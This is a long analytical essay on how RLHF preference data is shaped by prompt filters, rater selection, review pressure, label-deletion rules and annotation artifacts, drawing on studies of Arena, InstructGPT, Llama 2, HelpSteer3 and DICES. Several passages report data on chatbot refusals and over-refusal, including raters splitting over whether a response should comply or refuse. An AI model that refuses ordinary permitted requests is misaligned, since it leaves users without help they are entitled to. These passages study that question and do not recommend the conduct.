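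OpenAI adopted some of the proposed changes, deferred others and rejected the rest. It points out that participants judged responses in isolation, rating erotica, for instance, without considering children's safety. A ranking of four responses also can't show whether a looser rule would make mass political manipulation easier. These are good reasons not to decide policy by the rankings alone. But OpenAI could weigh the public's view against such risks only because it had collected that view.

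### Prompts that never reach a rater

Filters also remove whole subjects. Community Alignment's raters could write their own prompts, and the instructions suggested religion, family and politics. But Llama wrote the shared prompts, which many people answered, and the researchers told it to avoid subjects including mental or emotional health, physical health, politics, hate speech, child abuse and human rights.

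The paper's example of the grieving user would probably fail this filter. A rater could bring up a loss herself, but she would normally be the only person to judge those responses, so the data wouldn't show how ten people divide between spiritual and secular comfort. The reason to keep child abuse out of a crowdsourced project is obvious, but the case for excluding politics is much weaker in a dataset meant to capture conflicting values.

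The instructions also told raters to leave out names, addresses and anything else that could identify them. This is sensible for a public dataset, but it favors generic prompts. The best answer to a tenant's question may depend on details of her lease and letters that she is reluctant to share.

Publishers can hold back responses too. MLCommons released the prompts for its safety benchmark but withheld the models' responses because they might, for example, name hacker websites. It also kept specialized terms for hazards out of the prompts, and acknowledges in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* that this made the tests less effective. The benchmark is used to test models, not train them, but a company that kept such terms out of its training prompts would lose the same kind of information.

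Other rules let raters avoid distressing material. Google's contractors, for example, were allowed to skip some harmful prompts. If a colleague takes a skipped prompt, the label comes from someone with a higher tolerance for such material, who may also judge it differently. If nobody takes it, the reward model has to extrapolate from milder conversations.

### What a public comparison site shows and counts

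Visitors to Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, write their own prompts, which seems to avoid many of these problems. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) found that the prompts were diverse and good at separating strong models from weak ones, and that visitors' votes agreed well with experts' votes. But a prompt can distinguish a stronger model from a weaker one even if both would offer the griever the same secular comfort.

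In the site's main mode, the platform also chooses the models for visitors, as Chen and colleagues note, and it changes each model's odds of appearing as models come and go. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy last updated in April 2026, requires at least one publicly available model in every comparison and lets the company retire models, for instance when a newer version exists. Arena adjusts its scores because some models appear more often than others. This keeps the ranking fair to the models, but no adjustment can add a kind of response that none of them writes.

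One vote can also narrow the next choice. LMArena (2025) explains that when a visitor continues a conversation after voting, two new models respond, and both receive the winning response as context. About 30 percent of votes came after an earlier vote in the same session. A visitor who reluctantly picked the less bad of two condolence messages would continue from that message, whichever models answered next.

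According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes count towards the ranking only if the visitor cast them before seeing the models' names, which rules out comparisons where she picked the models herself. Since March 2026 Arena has also turned 10 percent of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* states that these votes have counted since May 12, but skips do not. Every counted vote from these chats is therefore a choice of A or B, and a visitor who skips because both responses are useless has no effect on the ranking. Arena found that these votes favored the response on the left and models from the same company as the one used earlier in the chat, and it corrected for both. In July, without giving a reason in the changelog, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onwards.

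Arena publishes only some of its data, and what it releases has varied. LMSYS (2023), the research group that then ran the site, tried to remove every conversation containing personal information. It used automated tools to flag unsafe conversations but kept some so that researchers could study them. The July 2025 release contained 140,000 conversations in full, including those that ended in a tie or "both bad". According to the current FAQ, Arena now offers prompts, votes and model pairings but not full conversation logs. Without the responses, a researcher can't tell whether a visitor preferred a good answer to a refusal or one refusal to another. Neither the FAQ nor the evaluation policy explains how Arena moderates prompts before the models answer, so it is unclear how many requests drop out at that stage.

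### Omissions that protect people

Some of these gaps are worth accepting. Nobody should have to read accounts of child abuse so that a company can learn which one is better written, and a visitor who types in her medical history shouldn't later find it in a public dataset. A company also loses little by not asking raters whether its chatbot should explain how to build a bomb, because it would refuse whatever they preferred.

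Raters rarely see traditional answers to everyday questions because of how developers sample responses. The reasons above don't explain this gap, since comparing a spiritual condolence with a secular one exposes raters to nothing dangerous. Adding one sentence to a prompt can restore many of the missing answers.

Politics, sexual content and legal advice are harder cases, because leaving them out may both prevent harm and hide real disagreement with the company's policy. OpenAI's study suggests that a company can ask about at least some of these subjects and still make the final decision itself. LMSYS's flags are a similar compromise for existing data, because researchers who find the material distressing can filter it out while others study it.

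Protecting raters can also leave users worse off. People will tell chatbots about abuse and self-harm whether or not anyone has rated such conversations, and they are among the users a poor answer can hurt most. I think it is better to pay a smaller group of trained, willing raters to compare responses on those subjects, with proper support, than to leave the comparisons out.

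## Choosing raters, reviewing their work and deleting disagreement

A rater's opinion can only reach the training data if the company hires her, keeps her on and keeps her labels. At each of these points, companies often check whether she agrees with their own researchers, a reviewer or the other raters.

### Hiring for agreement

OpenAI found InstructGPT's contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a labeling company. It wanted people who were good at noticing sensitive content, so its researchers labeled a set of prompts and responses themselves, marking anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, and measured how often applicants gave the same labels. They also compared applicants' rankings of several responses by overall quality with their own. Applicants answered delicate prompts, and the researchers graded their answers from 1 to 7. OpenAI couldn't legally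 hire people by demographic group, so it asked applicants for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to spot sensitive speech.

OpenAI's cutoffs for applicants were 75 percent agreement on both sensitive speech and rankings, and an average grade of 6 for the written answers. The cutoffs were soft and OpenAI made the final choice by judgment, so an applicant with 73 percent agreement may still have been accepted.

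An agreement score mixes up care and values. Suppose a ranking test has 100 comparisons. In 70 of them one response is clearly better, and the other 30 depend on values, such as whether a usable letter matters more than an exact deadline. Three applicants might score as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Applicant | Matches on 70 clear comparisons | Matches on 30 value comparisons | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
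| Careful, shares the researchers' values | 63 | 24 | 87 |
| Less careful, shares their values | 56 | 24 | 80 |
| Careful, has different values | 63 | 6 | 69 |

The cutoff admits the less careful applicant over the careful one who disagrees. That may suit a company that only wants raters to apply its own judgment, but not one that wants their labels as evidence of the raters' own views.

OpenAI also had only one contractor label most comparisons, to save money, so nobody would have noticed if contractors who passed the tests disagreed on those pairs. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), major public preference datasets have either one rater per item or a single consensus label.

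A company can also choose raters for their knowledge. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Nvidia required a relevant degree for science tasks, work experience in software engineering for coding tasks, and fluency for tasks in languages other than English. These requirements exclude people who can't judge the responses, regardless of which responses they prefer. They probably still narrow the range of opinions somewhat, since people with science degrees differ from the public in other ways.

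### Learning to predict the reviewer

Companies need a way to catch raters who click at random. In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) studied how such checks affect workers. ("Dispositif" is Michel Foucault's term for an arrangement of rules, practices and tools through which power operates.) Between 2019 and 2021 they collected 210 instruction documents and interviewed 55 people, mostly workers on three online platforms in Venezuela and at a labeling company in Buenos Aires.

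The platforms used three automatic checks. They gave a worker the same item again and treated a different answer as spam. They mixed in items that already had an answer and counted a mismatch as an error. According to the workers, the platforms also compared each answer with other people's and assumed that the most common one was correct.

Many instructions came with threats. One set told workers, "We value your individual opinion and review each result", then warned that anyone who gave low-quality responses would lose both the pay and the task. A worker who labeled hate speech said that, as a Latino, he read "kick the latinos out" as hateful, but he expected the client to disagree and mark that answer wrong.

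A simple calculation shows why raters in this position start to predict the reviewer. Suppose a rater earns w if the check accepts her label and loses L if it doesn't. She privately prefers Response B, and thinks the check will accept B with probability q and otherwise accept A. She would also give up an amount c to avoid misreporting her view. She marks B only if

q > 1/2 − c / (2(w + L))

If honesty is worth 10 cents to her and w + L is 20 cents, she marks B unless she thinks its chance of being accepted is below 25 percent. If w + L is $2, that threshold rises to 47.5 percent, and she is mostly guessing what the reviewer wants.

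The Venezuelan workers had a lot to lose from a ban. They earned about $20 a week on average, in a country where they put the monthly minimum wage at about $1. The platforms paid out only after a worker had earned a minimum of $5 to $12, so a ban could also wipe out money she had already earned. Workers wrote guides in Spanish, partly to help colleagues stick to the majority answer. If 60 of 100 raters prefer A and the other 40 learn that A is the safe choice, the labels can become almost unanimous even though nobody has changed her mind.

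Human review has a similar effect. When a reviewer corrects a label (or an arbitrator does, under China's annotation standard), the rater learns which answer to give next time. The company in Buenos Aires held meetings before new projects so that, as one of its analysts put it, "we all think in the same way". There is a reasonable case for this. A manager at a Bulgarian labeling company told Miceli and Posada that most problems come from people understanding a task differently, not from laziness. A machine learning engineer in Germany defined noise as "what doesn't fit your guidelines", which would include a considered objection to a guideline.

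Most of this work involved images, search results and content moderation, so it is better evidence of how review can change labels than of how often that happens in chatbot training. The effect of review also depends heavily on which items a company uses to test raters. A comparison in which one response is gibberish catches careless raters without teaching the others anything about the company's values. If the test items include contested cases, raters will learn which side the designers take on each.

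Conditions also differ between companies. Translated, which managed the multilingual part of Nvidia's dataset, lets raters appeal bad reviews and disciplinary decisions. Scale AI, which managed the rest, has an anonymous hotline. These channels can protect a rater's income, but they don't necessarily restore a label that a reviewer has changed.

Nvidia's data hint that vendors may influence labels in less obvious ways. Scale AI's raters mostly called one response "better", while Translated's more often said "slightly better". *HelpSteer3-Preference* suggests that Scale AI may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgments. It also suggests that Translated's multilingual prompts, which came from an older collection, may have been easier, leaving less difference between the responses. But the coding prompts came from the same collection, and Scale AI's raters still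 gave strong judgments on them. That makes the first explanation a little more likely, although coding and multilingual tasks differ in many other ways.

### Strain that raters share

Working conditions might change what raters prefer, as well as what they are willing to mark. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under sustained strain, for instance from reading distressing material, may come to favor responses that offer immediate and unconditional comfort. Suppose a fraction f of labels comes from raters in this state, which raises their chance of choosing the comforting response by δ. If p is the share who would choose it without the strain, then

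observed share = p + fδ

With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53 to 47. Hiring more raters under the same conditions wouldn't remove the shift. Agreement checks wouldn't detect it either, because raters whose preferences shift together still agree with one another.

A 53 to 47 split adds only about 0.12 to the gap between the two reward scores, but reinforcement learning can magnify the effect. In theory, full optimization multiplies the odds of the comforting response over the other response by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If λ is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 3.3.

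These numbers are only illustrations. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a hypothesis and a way to audit it, and they report no harm to any real model. The evidence that such work causes strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, with little direct evidence from people who compare chatbot responses. An auditor would look for preferences that drift during a rater's session or after a run of disturbing prompts. If labels stayed stable after the auditor controlled for topic, model version and changes to the guidelines, the hypothesis would lose support. Its most direct prediction is that raters favor unconditional comfort more as their exposure grows. Testing that requires records of individual raters, which outsiders don't have.

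### Deleting labels that don't fit

Meta filtered Llama 2's safety data using the raters' separate verdicts on whether each response was safe. It kept three kinds of pair:

| Chosen response | Other response | Share of safety data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | Safe | 47% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 35% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 18% |

It left out every pair in which the chosen response was unsafe and the other was safe, in the belief that people would also prefer the safer response.

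With this rule, the data can't contradict the belief, because the safe response wins every remaining comparison with an unsafe one. Suppose raters picked the safe response in 90 percent of these comparisons before the deletion, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 2.2. Afterward, the safe response wins 100 percent of the time, and no finite gap is large enough to match that.

Some of the excluded choices were probably slips, but others may have been deliberate. Suppose a user says he will take a drug tonight whatever the chatbot answers. One response refuses to discuss it, and the other explains how to lower the risk of an overdose. A rater may have to mark the second response unsafe under the guideline but still choose it because she thinks the user needs it. Her choice is evidence that the guideline is wrong in this case, and Meta's rule removes it. Meta could find such cases only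 because it asked about safety separately. A more detailed form therefore doesn't preserve a rater's judgment if the company uses the extra answers to filter the data.

Before anyone compares responses for Nvidia's *HelpSteer3-Preference*, raters flag tasks that nobody should rate, including requests for unsafe content, questions about the assistant itself, and requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. They must do so regardless of the user's intent, so the question about the landlord and the deposit would probably be removed as a request for legal advice.

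Three to five people rate each remaining pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale has no zero, but raters can answer that neither response is valid. Nvidia then processes the ratings in four steps:

1. It drops the pair if even one rater answered "Neither response is valid".
2. It keeps the three ratings that are closest to one another.
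3. It drops the pair if those three still differ by more than 2 points.
4. It averages the three and rounds to a whole number. If the result is 0, Nvidia publishes the pair as a tie but doesn't train reward models on it.

Suppose five people give ratings of −2, −2, −1, 2 and 3. The three closest ratings, −2, −2 and −1, average −1.67, which rounds to a label of −2 ("Response 1 is better"). Two of the five people preferred Response 2, one of them strongly, but their ratings don't affect the label.

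Together, these steps ensure that the three remaining raters all picked the same winner in every pair Nvidia uses for training. If their ratings favor different responses but lie within 2 points of one another, they must be a mix of −1 and 1. Any such mix averages a third of a point from zero and rounds to a tie, so Nvidia doesn't train on that pair.

The remaining ratings agree very well, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, but Nvidia credits this partly to the filtering, so the figure is a poor guide to how much the raters agreed beforehand. Nvidia excludes large disagreements because they suggest that a task was too subjective or that some raters missed something important. Deleting these pairs removes mistakes where raters missed something, but it also removes the only evidence that people want different things where the task was subjective.

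### What raters disagree about

To find out which explanation is more common, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual ratings behind two public datasets for *Diverging Preferences*. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each. HelpSteer2, the predecessor of Nvidia's newer dataset, has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each, including the high-disagreement pairs that Nvidia had removed before publication. Raters preferred different responses in 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. In 11 percent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who considered it significantly better.

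The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100 percent.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unclear request, with responses that read it differently | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
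| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste, not raters' mistakes. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* likewise takes the results to mean that pure annotation error explains fewer than a quarter of the cases. The table doesn't quite support this. Its last row covers errors in the responses, which raters may overlook or weigh differently, and no row covers a rater who clicked without reading. Two responses nearly always differ in length or format, so a random click could easily be mistaken for a difference in taste. The samples were also small, and the researchers agreed only moderately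 about the causes (kappa just under 0.6). Still, people do disagree about length and format, and carelessness is unlikely to explain most of those cases.

A company would want to know about some of the disputes over refusals. One MultiPref prompt asks for concepts for a video game about overthrowing the US government, and one response refuses while the other joins in enthusiastically. For another prompt, a hostile question about Latinos, both responses push back but in different ways. A company can reasonably impose one policy on such cases, but deleting the pairs that raters disagree on hides how many people would object to the policy.

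The researchers also tested whether reward models can identify pairs on which raters had split. They trained several based on a small Llama model and checked whether a narrow gap between a pair's two scores predicted a split. The Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, where 0.5 is guessing. Training on every individual label instead of the majority's choice didn't help. On MultiPref, it made the model less confident even on pairs where raters agreed, lowering the average predicted chance of the chosen response from 79 to 67 percent.

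A distributional reward model did better. It predicts a range of likely scores for each response, so it can distinguish a response everyone finds mediocre from one that some love and others hate. The best version scored 0.65 on HelpSteer2. Another scored 0.62 on MultiPref and picked the raters' preferred response as often as the ordinary model did. The results are modest, but they suggest that the individual labels contain useful information. A company that has already deleted the minority's labels can't train such a model.

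Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't avoid the problem. An AI judge picked a winner in 74 percent of the divided MultiPref pairs, almost the same share as when people agreed. When human raters were divided over whether to comply or refuse, the judge favored the compliant response in 68 percent of pairs and the refusal in 18 percent. When both responses refused, it tended to prefer those that suggested professional help and reject those that flatly said they couldn't comply. These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

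### Who disagrees about safety

Most preference datasets have too few raters per item to show whether disagreement follows any pattern. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) instead asked 123 people in the United States to judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Each rater answered 16 safety questions about the chatbot's last reply, and a "yes" to any of them counted as judging the conversation unsafe. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, which left 104 judgments of every conversation.

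A trust and safety expert, one of the in-house staff who write rater guidelines, had also judged each conversation, and five other experts had checked the verdict. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority in 34 percent of cases. In 30 percent only the expert label was "unsafe", and in 4 percent only the crowd's was. If the experts had adjudicated, they would have overturned the majority in about 119 of the 350 conversations, usually in the stricter direction. The experts may have recognized dangers that other people missed, or applied a policy that most people would find too strict. Disagreement would probably be much less common in ordinary conversations, since these 350 were chosen to be difficult.

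With the usual three to five raters, a substantial minority can easily go unnoticed. If 30 percent of people would call a reply unsafe, most raters on a random panel of five will call it safe about 84 percent of the time. In about one panel in six, no rater will call it unsafe.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) analyzed the DICES data together with ratings from India and the United States, 252 raters in all. Neither race nor gender alone had much effect on the ratings, but some combinations did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to judge a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. Younger raters also chose "unsafe" more often, according to the paper's discussion and plot, though one passage in the results reports the opposite.

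Some groups were very small. The chance that an Indigenous rater called a conversation unsafe rose from 20 percent for benign conversations to 53 percent for extreme ones, while for White raters the two figures differed by only 11 points. But only ten raters identified as Indigenous, so a few of them could account for much of this difference. Models that included combinations of traits predicted ratings about as well as simpler ones. The results are a good reason to recruit broadly, but they don't let anyone predict a person's view of safety from her demographic group.

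Even in this dataset, which was meant to preserve minority views, disagreement counted against raters. The researchers flagged people who worked unusually fast or slowly, kept giving the same answer, or disagreed with others unusually often, then read their responses before deciding whom to remove. Without that review, they would have excluded people for holding those views.

The filter also changed the make-up of the DICES group, removing 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women. The men may have been less careful, but a company that filters its raters should still check who is left, even if it never looks at their opinions.

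### Telling error from opinion

Some disagreement is error. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends fixing sources of noise such as inattention, unclear guidelines and mistakes, but keeping and studying disagreement when a task requires raters to draw on their own beliefs and experience. This rule works for whole tasks, but a single comparison can contain both kinds of disagreement, as when some raters forgive Response B's wrong deadline and others miss it.

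Repeating a question can help identify careless raters, who will often give a different answer the second time. But people who never had a firm opinion can also change their answers, and a rater who has learned to predict the reviewer may be perfectly consistent.

A better test is to ask raters for their reasons. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had raters label how one sentence relates to another, for instance whether the second follows from the first, and explain each label. The raters then judged whether each explanation made sense with its label. For the deposit letters, "I chose B because its deadline is correct" would fail, but "I chose B because the tenant can send the letter today" would pass, even with a reviewer who prefers A. In ordinary adjudication that reviewer would replace the label, but here she only decides whether the reason makes sense. GPT-4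 was the best automatic method of finding errors but did worse than people. Newer models would probably do better. People can make up a good reason for a careless choice, so asking for reasons will miss some errors.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) is a statistical alternative that needs no explanations. It uses information about raters' backgrounds to keep systematic disagreements between groups and remove the rest as noise. On synthetic data, it recovered the correct answers better than traditional ways of combining labels. Real data will be harder. In DICES, some differences appeared only when the researchers combined race with gender, which leaves few people in each group. Many good reasons to dissent also have nothing to do with demographics. The disagreement of the rater who once fought for her deposit would look like noise unless the dataset recorded that experience.

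The safest order for a company is to first remove raters for behavior that doesn't depend on their opinions, such as answering impossibly fast or giving every question the same answer, and then ask for reasons on a sample of the pairs raters still disagree about. Aroyo and colleagues removed raters based on speed and repeated answers, and acknowledge that separating sincere disagreement from error needs more work.

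Nvidia could first compare the short justifications it already collected for *HelpSteer3-Preference* to see whether the ratings it discarded came with worse reasons than the ones it kept. The longer explanations that raters wrote for their helpfulness scores would probably reveal less, because the guideline makes raters open with a set formula and tells them to avoid phrases like "I think that".

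## How instructions and platform norms leave patterns in the labels

Nvidia's set formula makes thousands of explanations start the same way, and someone who hadn't read the guideline might conclude that people naturally explain their choices like that. This is an annotation artifact, a pattern that comes from how a company collected its data rather than from what people judged. Much of the evidence on artifacts comes from older datasets in which crowdworkers wrote the text themselves.

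### Guessing the answer from half the question

SNLI and MultiNLI are large datasets used to test whether a model can identify how two sentences relate. To build them, researchers gave crowdworkers a sentence, such as a photo caption, and asked for three more: one that is definitely true given the first, one that might be true and one that is definitely false. The model is given the original sentence and one of the new ones and has to name the relation, which should require both sentences.

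Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, gave a simple classifier only the sentence a worker had written, without the original sentence it was paired with. The classifier still predicted the right relation for 67 percent of SNLI's test pairs and about 53 percent of MultiNLI's, while always guessing the most common answer would have scored about 35 percent. It could do this because the workers' shortcuts left wording that revealed the answer. To write a false sentence, for example, they often used "no" or "nobody", or said that someone was sleeping.

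Some of the shortcuts resemble the example in SNLI's guideline. For the sentence "Two dogs are running through a field", the guideline gave "There are animals outdoors" as definitely true and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as possibly true. In the finished dataset, "outdoors" and "animal" were among the five words most typical of definitely true sentences, and possibly true sentences often mentioned a purpose. Gururangan and colleagues think the example probably primed the workers. But they had no comparison group of workers who hadn't seen it, and many of the photos showed dogs, which makes "animal" an obvious choice.

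The artifacts inflated test scores. The best of three more advanced models scored 86.5 percent on all of SNLI but 72.7 percent on the pairs that the simple classifier got wrong. Deleting the easy pairs isn't a reliable fix, because if researchers remove every false sentence containing "no", the word becomes a sign that a sentence is *not* false. Meta's filter for Llama 2 similarly made safety a sign of the winning response.

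Workers' personal habits can also become artifacts. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examines three datasets in which a few people wrote many of the examples. One worker wrote 24 percent of the science questions in OpenBookQA. Telling a model who wrote each question raised its accuracy from 52.2 to 56.4 percent. Accuracy fell by up to 23 points on questions by workers whose writing the model hadn't seen in training.

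Geva and colleagues tested whether those workers had simply written harder questions by moving some of each of the most prolific workers' questions into the training set, one worker at a time. Accuracy on that person's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points, so the model had mainly lacked exposure to their style. The same step barely helped on MultiNLI, which is far larger and depends less on a few people. About 40 contractors produced InstructGPT's human data, so a reward model could in principle learn their habits too, though choosing a response leaves less room for personal style than writing one.

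### Patterns that start in the instructions

Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, looked for the source of such patterns in the instructions for 14 datasets, which consist mostly of questions that crowdworkers wrote to test reading or reasoning. They read the example questions in each set of instructions, listed recurring phrases of two or more words, merged similar ones and kept the most frequent as the "dominant pattern". Then they searched the workers' questions for that pattern.

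For instance, all three examples in the instructions for one part of MC-TACO, a dataset about time, contained "how long did". The researchers broadened this pattern to "how long" followed by any auxiliary verb, such as "was" or "does".

| Dataset | Dominant pattern | Share of instruction examples | Share of training data | Share of test data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MC-TACO (durations) | "How long did..." | 100% | – | 87.6% |
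| ClariQ | "Are you...", "Would you...", "Do you..." | 72.2% | 85.1% | 89.0% |
| DROP | "How many yards...", "How many points..." | 70.0% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| ROPES | "Which is..." | 42.9% | 74.1% | 20.7% |
| Quoref | "What is the name..." | 36.4% | 57.0% | 60.0% |
| HybridQA | "Which is..." | 29.4% | 25.7% | 15.1% |

Across all 14 datasets, the dominant pattern appeared in an average of 72.7 percent of the instruction examples and 60.5 percent of the collected questions. In five datasets, including ClariQ and Quoref, it was more common in the workers' questions than in the examples.

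The overlap alone doesn't prove that workers copied the examples, since anyone writing questions about durations will write "how long" fairly often. Parmar and colleagues reply that datasets for similar tasks have different dominant patterns, each matching its own instructions. A small experiment in their appendix is more convincing. Ten graduate students in language technology wrote questions from instructions with and without examples. They often asked "how long" without examples, but examples raised its share of questions from 38 to 68 percent. The share for "what is the name" rose from 8 to 32 percent. Ten students can give only a rough estimate of the effect on crowdworkers.

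The team tested how this affected models by training them on seven of the datasets and scoring them separately on questions with and without the dominant pattern. The scores are F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 100.

| Model | Training data | Questions with the pattern | Other questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller | Only questions with the pattern | 55.9 | 42.2 |
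| Smaller | All questions | 56.4 | 52.4 |
| Larger | Only questions with the pattern | 54.5 | 50.0 |
| Larger | All questions | 54.8 | 53.4 |

The larger model seems much less sensitive to the pattern, but only the smaller model's averages include DROP, which had by far the largest gap. Without DROP, the smaller model's gap in the first row falls from 13.7 points to 8.6, still about twice the larger model's. In a second family of models, size made almost no difference after training on all questions.

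A gap could also mean that the other questions are harder. They weren't harder on DROP, where a model trained on all the questions scored 78.9 on the others, slightly better than on the "how many" pattern. A model trained only on that pattern scored 31.8 on the others, though the larger size of the full training set may explain some of the difference. On ClariQ, the gap probably does reflect difficulty, because adding the other questions to the training data didn't help the smaller model with them at all.

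Parmar and colleagues recommend giving each worker a different random sample from a large and growing pool of examples. A company that collects preference data could easily do the same, so that no single example influences every rater.

### An instruction's effect and a rater's taste

Raters who compare responses mostly choose text instead of writing it, but examples can still teach them to mark down certain features. A tutor who remembers that xAI faulted Grok for the word "however" might also mark down a medical answer that uses it, even if the word introduces an important qualification.

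A rater's taste is what she would choose without the instruction. The instruction's effect is the change it makes:

effect = share choosing B with the instruction − share choosing B without it

Measuring the effect of a rule requires the same raters, prompts and responses with and without it. In the deposit example, 73 of 100 raters chose Response B when using their own judgment, but only 5 did under a rule that any factual error loses, so the rule reduced B's share by 68 percentage points. A dataset collected under the rule contains only the second result.

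In practice no baseline is free of instructions, since raters learn what to look for even from "Which response is better?" A rater's taste also varies from one occasion to the next. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks a response in 75 percent of contexts may have a real but weak preference. They would not count variation as preference if it depends on the wording of the question or the order of the responses, because a model shouldn't learn from either.

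Researchers can run a cleaner test with a game, because they can teach everyone the same values. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people how to score points by driving a vehicle across a grid to a goal, then asked them to compare short stretches of driving. They randomly assigned people to groups and tried to get each group to judge the stretches in a particular way.

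One way to score a path is to count the points earned along it. Another is to measure how far it falls short of the best possible play, a shortfall called regret in the paper. Suppose each move loses 1 point, a coin earns 1 and the goal earns 50. The vehicle starts five moves from the goal. A three-move detour that picks up a coin scores −2 but leaves the vehicle eight moves from the goal, so the best total it can still reach is 40. Three moves straight toward the goal score −3, but the vehicle can still reach 45. The detour has earned more points so far, but it has more regret than the direct path.

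| What the researchers changed | People per group | Shift toward points earned | Shift toward regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Displayed the relevant number beside each path | 39–43 | Clear | Clear |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Clear | Clear |
| Taught it in one game, then tested in another | 10 | Clear | None |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Small | Not significant |

The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people slightly toward counting points. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" was meant to move them toward judging by regret, but they already leaned that way under the neutral question, which left less room for change.

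Rewording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places, the researchers wrote a question to make people judge paths by their expected results, luck included. The question instead moved people significantly toward judging the quality of the decisions.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues want this influence because an algorithm learns better when people choose in the way it assumes. Most of the changes led to better learned rewards, but training people to count points clearly did not. Those people followed the method closely, yet the rewards learned from their choices worked comparatively poorly, so consistent labels that fit a model's assumptions can still be bad training data.

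The groups were small, and the two criteria mostly coincide in chatbot training, where a response is usually a single step. The sizes of these effects are therefore a poor guide to chatbot labels. But people who had learned identical values made different choices because they were trained differently or asked a different question, and there is no obvious reason why chatbot raters would not do the same.

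What raters believe about a system can also affect their labels. In a driving-simulator study, *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) used videos of safe or unsafe driving to change what participants believed about a self-driving car's abilities, and this significantly changed which driving they preferred. A guideline that describes the chatbot as often unreliable could plausibly make raters favor cautious answers, even without an instruction to do so.

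### Opposite preferences on different platforms

Raters on different platforms can reward opposite things. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) developed a way to find such differences without deciding in advance what to look for, and applied it to seven public datasets.

The method turns each of the two responses in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns 32 recurring kinds of difference, or features, in each dataset, about four of which are active in a typical pair. A language model describes each feature, such as "uses emojis", and another checks the description against new pairs. Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, after controlling for length.

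The features predict raters' choices fairly well, scoring 0.67 on average, compared with 0.77 for a full reward model and 0.5 for guessing. In Community Alignment, 60 percent of raters' written explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33 percent for randomly chosen inactive features.

To compare platforms, the researchers had a language model mark the same features in up to 10,000 pairs per dataset. Several features had opposite effects:

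| Feature | Where it helps a response win | Where it hurts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flippant jokes instead of advice | Reddit, Arena | HH-RLHF |
| Informal tone | Reddit, Arena | HH-RLHF, PRISM |
| Critical stance that stresses harms | Reddit | Community Alignment |
| Refusing or deflecting unethical requests | HH-RLHF | Arena |

In HH-RLHF, the dataset from Anthropic's 2022 work, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered a response's chance of winning by 14 points. On Arena, refusing a request lowered it by 31 points, the largest effect the researchers found there. Developers often mix such datasets, so one reward model may have to learn from both.

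### Why the contrast can't isolate the instructions

Anthropic's workers had instructions in favor of polite refusals and Arena's visitors had none, so it is tempting to credit the instructions for the difference. But Movva and colleagues describe a preference dataset as the product of three steps:

P(prompt) × P(two responses, given the prompt) × P(label, given the prompt and responses)

All three can differ between platforms, and the last one also depends on both who the raters are and what the company told them.

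People can type the same prompt for different reasons. Someone who asks for sexual roleplay on Arena presumably wants it. Anthropic asked its workers to provoke the model, so a worker who typed the same request may have had no interest in the answer. An Arena visitor who votes against a refusal and an Anthropic worker who votes for one could therefore have the same views about what chatbots should do.

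Prompts can also create an apparent preference that nobody holds. In Community Alignment, mentioning sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points because the topic was irrelevant to most of the prompts where it came up. The raters weren't especially hostile to environmentalism, and 75 percent described themselves as politically center or left. A reward model could still learn to penalize sustainability in answers where it is relevant.

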